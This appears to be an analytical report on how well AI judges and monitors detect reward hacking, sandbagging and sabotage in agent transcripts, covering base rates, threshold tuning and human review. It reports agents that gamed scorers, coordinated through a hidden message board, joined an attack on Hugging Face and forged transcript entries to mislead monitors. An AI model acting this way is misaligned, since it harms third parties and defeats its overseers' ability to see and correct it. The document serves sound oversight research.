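The second version was about as hard for Nemotron as for Muse Spark, which is good evidence that the difficulty was not specific to the builder. Claude Opus 5's smaller drop may just reflect greater ability, but some of the difficulty could also be specific to weaker models or the Muse family. Ten tasks with one attempt each are too few to tell. Makers of judge benchmarks could likewise test a few outside judges before release and check for examples on which only the builders do unusually well or badly.

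### Tuning on the test

People can contaminate a test even if the judge has never seen it. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck on the test examples. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* openly reports, in its appendix, judges' results on the same examples that the researchers used to select prompts and set thresholds.

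The researchers set a separate threshold for each judge and task, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5%. On 1,577 coding responses, Kimi K2.5 caught 87.1% of the hacks with a false alarm rate of 4.7%, and Qwen3 235B caught 67.3% with a rate of 3.5%. The false alarm rates are low partly because the researchers chose the thresholds to make them low. New examples would be needed to show that the rates stay below 5%.

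The inflation from choosing a prompt depends mainly on the number of examples. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts that are equally good and whose errors are independent. If each has a true accuracy a, the best measured accuracy among them will on average be about

a + 1.54 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where n is the number of examples. With 1,577 examples and a true accuracy of 86%, the best prompt would appear about 1.3 points better than it is. The same appendix has a test on written biographies with only 93 examples, where accuracy was around 60%. There the inflation would be nearly 8 points. In practice it would usually be smaller, since different prompts for one judge tend to fail on the same examples.

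Choosing the threshold on the test examples doesn't guarantee a good result. Qwen3 235B still caught only 14.1% of the hacks in medical conversations. On the biographies, it gave so few different scores that no usable threshold met the 5% target for false alarms, and its false alarm rate was 25.4%. With reasoning switched on, the rate was 18.6%, a difference of about four biographies, since the published rates imply that about 59 were benign.

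The appendix describes one precaution against a different leak. The researchers told the judge how the task's scorer worked, but not which loophole they expected the model to exploit. If they had named it, they would have measured how well the judge recognises a known trick, which is much easier than finding a new one.

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt and threshold on one group of examples and measure performance on another. If there are too few examples, researchers can set the threshold on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Swapping works less well for prompts, because a person who has read the judge's mistakes on one half can't forget them when writing a prompt for the other. Researchers should therefore settle the prompt's wording before looking at any test results. METR largely avoided the problem because it did not refine its prompt.

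Anyone who uses a public benchmark can do this kind of tuning. If teams try 100 equally good judges on TRACE's 517 transcripts, each with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best will score about 75% by chance. The owner of a held-back set can reduce the problem by limiting how often each team submits a judge and by returning only a total score instead of a verdict on each transcript.

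## Whether test results hold in deployment

A benchmark can be unrepresentative even if every example in it is plausible, meaning that a real agent could behave that way. A benchmark is representative if each kind of case appears in it about as often as in the transcripts the judge will read later. Reviewers can confirm that an example is plausible, but they usually can't tell how often agents behave that way. TRACE's reviewers rated its transcripts as highly realistic, for instance, but those ratings are weak evidence that the collection as a whole resembles the work of real coding agents.

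TRACE is unrepresentative partly by design, because Deshpande and colleagues asked for a distinctive scenario in every transcript. The largest subject is embedded systems, such as sensors, firmware and robots, with 10.9% of the transcripts. Software testing has 9.3%, and some transcripts concern quantum computing. This variety helps to show whether a judge can handle unfamiliar subjects, but few companies' coding agents would do this mix of work.

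MALT's runs come from 21 models and 86 families of tasks, most of which METR uses to measure what models can do. METR built MALT to check the judges in its own evaluations, and the runs in MALT are fairly similar to the ones those judges review. A company whose agents maintain billing software has less reason to expect a judge to perform the same way on its runs as on MALT.

### Base rates and human review

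The base rate is how often misbehaviour occurs in the transcripts the judge reads. It is about half in TRACE and exactly half in AutoMonitor-Bench, but it may be tiny in ordinary use. Suppose a judge catches a share d of misbehaving transcripts and flags a share f of benign ones. If the base rate is π, the share of its flags that are correct is

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

METR's best judge caught 87% of reward hacking with a 5% false alarm rate at the setting METR considers workable. The table shows how such a judge would perform on 100,000 transcripts if both rates stayed the same.

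| Base rate | Misbehaving transcripts | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 43,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 870 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. A flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by d/f, which is 17.4 here. It raises even odds to about 17 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 only to about 1 to 57.

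Base rates of one in a hundred or lower are realistic for some behaviours, as CAISI's search of SWE-bench Verified submissions showed.

A low base rate makes human review much less productive without making it much shorter. The judge in the table raises 5,820 flags when one transcript in a hundred contains misbehaviour and 5,082 when one in a thousand does, because most flags are false alarms in both cases. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each flag, finding one real case takes about 1 hour 40 minutes at the higher base rate and over 14 hours at the lower one. After dismissing fifty false alarms, a reviewer may also read the next flag less carefully.

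Reviewers could save time by starting with the most suspicious transcripts, but only if the judge's scores differ enough to rank them. METR's judges mostly gave either 0 or 10, so thousands of flagged transcripts could end up with the same score.

#### What large deployments imply

A false alarm rate of 5% is suitable for an evaluation with a few hundred runs but would be unworkable at the scale of some companies' internal monitoring. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. At 5%, ten million benign transcripts would have produced 500,000 false alarms.

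OpenAI's moderate alerts came from at most about one transcript in 10,000, so their false alarm rate can't have been much above 0.01%, which is 500 times stricter than METR's setting. A threshold that strict could easily miss more misbehaviour. The number of alerts doesn't show how much, because a low number could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor rarely raises an alert even when they misbehave.

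Some incidents are rarer still. According to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the search identified four models that had reached the open internet. Even if each had done so in a hundred transcripts, the base rate would be about one in 1.2 million. A judge with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged about 24 million harmless transcripts. TNW points out that a company's duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act begins when it knows about them, and describes the disclosure as a detailed account of how expensive it is to know.

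If misbehaviour occurs in one in a thousand cases, a judge that catches 87% of it needs a false alarm rate below 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the judge on about 3,300 benign examples and seeing no false alarms. None of the four main benchmarks has that many reviewed benign examples.

#### Measuring the rates on local transcripts

Developers can measure false alarms on their own transcripts quite easily. When almost all the transcripts are benign, the share that the judge flags is close to its false alarm rate, and developers can read some of the flagged ones to estimate how many are correct. They can then adjust the threshold until the number of flags is manageable.

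The number of flags is a poor guide to the base rate itself. If the judge flags a share q of all transcripts, the base rate is

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 5.1% of a company's transcripts. With a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and a catch rate of 87%, about 0.1% of the transcripts would contain misbehaviour. But a 5% false alarm rate measured on MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign runs has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If the true rate is 3.7%, about 1.7% of the transcripts would contain misbehaviour, and if it is 5.1% or more, there may be none. People would have to read a random sample of transcripts, or at least the flagged ones, to narrow the estimate.

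The miss rate is much harder to measure in deployment, because the missed cases are among the unflagged transcripts. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the judge in the table misses 13 misbehaving transcripts among the nearly 95,000 it does not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those would most likely contain none of the 13. Developers therefore depend on benchmarks mainly to estimate the miss rate, which is also the figure most affected by which kinds of misbehaviour the benchmark includes.

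### The mix of misbehaviour

A judge's overall catch rate is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour:

D = Σₖ wₖdₖ

Here dₖ is the judge's catch rate for kind k, and wₖ is that kind's share of all misbehaviour. A benchmark can measure each dₖ correctly and still give a misleading average, because its makers choose the weights.

TRACE's judges had much higher Match Rates for mechanical test exploits (0.6 to 0.95) than for hacks that depend on context and intent (0 to 0.4). Match Rates aren't catch rates, but suppose a judge catches 90% of mechanical hacks and 20% of contextual ones. It would catch 83% of all hacks if nine in ten were mechanical, but only 27% if nine in ten were contextual.

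The mix can change because a developer improves its tests. Suppose agents commit 90 mechanical hacks and 10 contextual ones, and better protection of the test files then prevents 85 of the mechanical hacks. The same judge would now catch an average of 6.5 of the remaining 15, or 43%, because most of those are contextual hacks, which are harder to detect. The developer might wrongly conclude that its judge had deteriorated, or continue to quote the 83% from the original test.

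Recognising contextual hacks can require a lot of expertise. Li and colleagues describe an example from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR's researchers saw agents freeze parts of the model or stop training the moment they reached the target. The researchers needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate optimisation. A judge with the whole transcript might find all the relevant commands but still be unable to determine whether the contest allowed them.

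*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) found a similar gap in a benchmark on identifying agents' consequential decisions. Methods that were better at retrieving the evidence for a decision were sometimes worse at interpreting it. A test that rewards finding suspicious passages could therefore overestimate how well a judge handles cases that depend on context.

Separate results for each kind of misbehaviour would let developers apply their own weights. A developer that expects half of its agents' hacks to be contextual would calculate an overall catch rate of 55% for the judge in the example. The calculation is only as accurate as the developer's guess about the mix, and it leaves out kinds of hack that nobody has identified. The rates for individual categories are also imprecise when each has only a few examples, as in TRACE. Developers would often do better to use a few broad groups and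 calculate the result for several possible mixes.

### Transfer to unfamiliar cases

Training a judge on one kind of misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting another. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct to detect insecure code, it caught every new example of insecure code, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. A test on insecure code alone would have made the judge look nearly perfect.

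Broadening the training set to all 153,581 samples made the model better at detecting safety violations and reduced its false alarms overall. But the model then missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues describe specification gaming as unseen by this model, so even a very large training set can leave out important kinds of misbehaviour.

The miss rate alone doesn't show why performance fell. The model may have become more reluctant to flag anything, which would lower false alarms and raise misses even if it could still rank transcripts by how suspicious they were. The lower false alarm rate after training on the full set is consistent with this. In Quan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made a model better on average at ranking examples from datasets it hadn't trained on, but also made it overconfident. If the same happened here,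 a new threshold for flagging might recover some of the missed cases. Yang and colleagues' yes-or-no results can't show whether it would.

Yang and colleagues trained small models in only one way and did not try methods that might transfer better, such as training on contrasting pairs or introducing harder examples gradually. Their results are still a good reason to test a fine-tuned judge on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data.

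#### From synthetic to natural examples

HackBench contains both injected and natural hacks, so it could show how well results on one carry over to the other, but the main results that Li and colleagues report combine the two. Claude Opus 5's combined F1 of 64.9 could come from 70 on injected hacks and 49 on natural ones, in which case the score on injected hacks would greatly overstate how well the judge detects what agents actually do. It could also come from 60 on injected hacks and 80 on natural ones, in which case the score on injected hacks would understate it.

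MALT can't provide this comparison either, because its natural and elicited examples mostly show different kinds of misbehaviour. The comparison would need a benchmark with natural and synthetic examples of the same kind of hack, preferably from the same agents and tasks.

#### From short transcripts to long ones

Results from short sessions may also fail to hold on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven judges on artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The requested information appeared halfway through, and the agent then kept working. Two of the judges were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict this.

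An average over judges can hide such failures. In the condition where the judges in *The Oversight Gap* did best, their average score fell only from 90.0% on single-turn sessions to 86.3% at 16 turns. Someone choosing a judge based on that average could pick one that fails on long transcripts.

Most requests and responses in AutoMonitor-Bench are between tens and several thousand tokens long, and the fine-tuning experiment left out anything longer than 32,768 tokens. Transcripts of long research projects can be many times longer. Li and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Martin and Roger and by Jotautaitė and colleagues, which found that existing benchmarks may overestimate how well judges perform because the benchmarks use fairly short transcripts and a narrow range of hacks. HackBench's transcripts are much longer, but all come from machine-learning research. A developer whose agents spend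 hours on other kinds of work would have to test judges on its own long transcripts.

### Cases missing from the benchmark

Some kinds of misbehaviour are missing from benchmarks because nobody has found a natural example. METR found no unprompted cases for most of its categories of sandbagging, including the most severe ones. Its 78% catch rate for sandbagging therefore depends heavily on elicited runs, and doesn't show how often a judge would catch a model that sandbagged without being prompted.

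METR states that strong results on MALT are neither "sufficient nor necessary" for detecting real risks. They aren't sufficient because real sandbagging may be impossible to recognise from a transcript. A model that deliberately imitates a weaker one makes the same kinds of mistakes. Strong results on every part of MALT may not be necessary either, because some labels cover behaviour that may be harmless, such as reasoning about whether a task is a test. A developer might reasonably use a judge that ignores such reasoning and flags only actual sabotage.

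A mathematical limit lies behind the first of these points. Let P be the distribution of transcripts from misbehaving agents and Q the distribution from honest ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they assign to any set of transcripts A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

A judge's flags pick out one such set, so its catch rate can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than this distance:

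d − f ≤ TV(P, Q)

If both kinds of agent produce the same distribution of transcripts, every judge flags them equally often, however capable it is. *The Oversight Gap* includes a condition like this, in which the transcript carried no information about the correct verdict. Judges scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every transcript length, consistent with the predicted 50%. Longer transcripts did not help because the extra text was equally uninformative.

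Sandbagging probably isn't that extreme in most cases, since even a careful agent may leave some trace in its reasoning or outputs. But if the distance were only 0.1, a judge with a false alarm rate of 5% could catch at most 15% of the cases. To catch more, the judge would need other evidence, such as the agent's results on related tasks, because labelling more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't raise this limit. METR concludes that developers probably shouldn't rely on reading transcripts to catch sandbagging.

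Judges also miss obvious hacks, as METR's did in its evaluation of GPT-5. METR considers the number of hacks it found there consistent with the results on MALT. A judge with an 87% catch rate misses 13% of cases, and some of those may be obvious. METR thinks better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable models could substantially reduce such failures.

### When agents act together

The four main benchmarks label each transcript separately, but agents can misbehave as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from the same repository, and some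 discovered that they could leave messages by creating directories in its cache.

About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR believes they joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

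A judge that read one of these transcripts at a time could have noticed plenty of misbehaviour. Some agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding the others, and recognised that the attack was outside their task. But the judge could have learned little from one transcript about the size of the operation or who was organising it. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced back to it.

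Group behaviour can also make an individual transcript misleading. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. Read alone, such a run might look like incompetence or sandbagging. A judge would need the other agents' messages to understand why the agent had accepted the risk.

The number of agents involved can make an incident easier to notice, though. If a judge caught only 1% of the 700 attackers' transcripts and its errors were independent, it would still have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one. The real chance would be lower, because the agents shared techniques and the judge's errors would be correlated. A reviewer could also mistake a single flag for an isolated case and close it without looking for connections. A benchmark would need to present whole groups of transcripts along with the records of the systems the agents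 shared, and ask the judge which agents had worked together. TRACE's groups of transcripts don't test this, because each transcript is a separate conversation.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. They developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such false entries, all on a small scale. A judge that reads only the transcript can't detect a well-made false entry, and none of the four main benchmarks was designed to test for this. Agents may learn to hide whatever their judge looks for, so a test without such agents may overestimate how well the judge will do.

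METR encountered the limits of AI judges in its own investigation of about 1,300 very long transcripts. It spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The model it used to sort the messages was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories.

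### From a flag to a human decision

A correct flag is useful only if someone acts on it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how companies review transcripts of their own agents after the agents have acted. A judge flags suspicious transcripts, and later filters may discard some of the flags. Human reviewers then read the remaining flagged transcripts and decide whether to escalate them.

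The share of misbehaviour that people finally escalate is a product of four rates:

share escalated = c × d × s × r

where c is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the system monitors, d is the judge's catch rate, s is the share of correct flags that survive the filters, and r is the share of the surviving cases that reviewers escalate. Suppose the judge catches 87%, as METR's best did. If the system monitors 90% of the transcripts, the filters keep 70% of correct flags and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, people will escalate only 44% of the misbehaviour.

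Filters are necessary because so many flags are false alarms. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the judge in the earlier table raises 5,082 flags for every 100,000 transcripts. A filter that keeps 70% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones would reduce this to about 311 and raise the share that are correct from 1.7% to 20%. It would also discard 26 of the 87 cases the judge caught. This may well be worthwhile, but anyone who knows only the judge's catch rate can't tell that the company's filter is discarding some of those cases.

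GovAI finds that published figures leave out what happens after a monitor flags a transcript. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then get through the later filters and reach a person. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about this kind of monitoring.

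OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. As GovAI points out, this is little reassurance if employees notice only the obvious cases. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many interactions they reported. If they had reported 20, a perfect match would still be consistent with a catch rate of 86% for incidents of that kind. IT Brief UK adds that the monitor found incidents that employees might have missed. This shows the monitor is useful, but not how many incidents both it and the employees missed.

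GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review;
- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate;
- the delay between an attack and its detection.

The first three correspond to c, d × s and r in the formula above. The delay matters because an accurate review can still come too late. In the ExploitGym incident, the attack on Hugging Face began three days after the first message on the main board, so a team that reviewed flags once a week might not have found the board until the attack was under way.

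GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for, because otherwise the two figures based on them mean little. Tests of reviewers can also be unrealistic, because reviewers who know they are reading planted cases may be more alert than usual, and a special test set lacks the usual stream of false alarms. Companies could get more realistic results by mixing synthetic attacks into the ordinary queue, as long as someone records which cases are synthetic.

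### What synthetic tests can still measure

Without synthetic tests, there is often no way to test whether a judge can detect rare and severe misbehaviour. If a kind of sabotage occurs in one transcript in a million, collecting 100 natural examples would mean searching about 100 million transcripts and recognising every case. The sabotage would already have happened 100 times by then, and it would be irresponsible to wait for a serious attack to find out whether a monitor can detect one.

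Synthetic tests also help developers to interpret the absence of alerts. OpenAI's monitor raised no alert of the highest severity for a real conversation in tens of millions of transcripts. Suppose a monitor would catch a share d of the severe cases, and it raises no alert in n transcripts. Using the same 5% standard as for a judge with no false alarms, the highest base rate still reasonably consistent with this record is about

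π ≈ 3 / (n × d)

For ten million transcripts and a monitor that catches 90% of severe cases, this upper limit is one case in three million. If the monitor catches only 1%, the limit is about one in 33,000, so there could be some 300 severe cases even though the monitor flagged none. Without natural examples, developers can estimate d, the share of severe cases the monitor catches, only by testing it on cases they have made.

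Failures on these tests are usually more informative than successes. A monitor that misses a crude, openly planned act of sabotage will probably miss many subtler ones too, but catching the crude act doesn't show that it would catch the subtler ones. Developers can partly test this by making several versions of the same attack, from blatant to well hidden, and finding the point at which the monitor stops catching them. They can then tell which attacks would get through, even without knowing how subtle real attacks will be.
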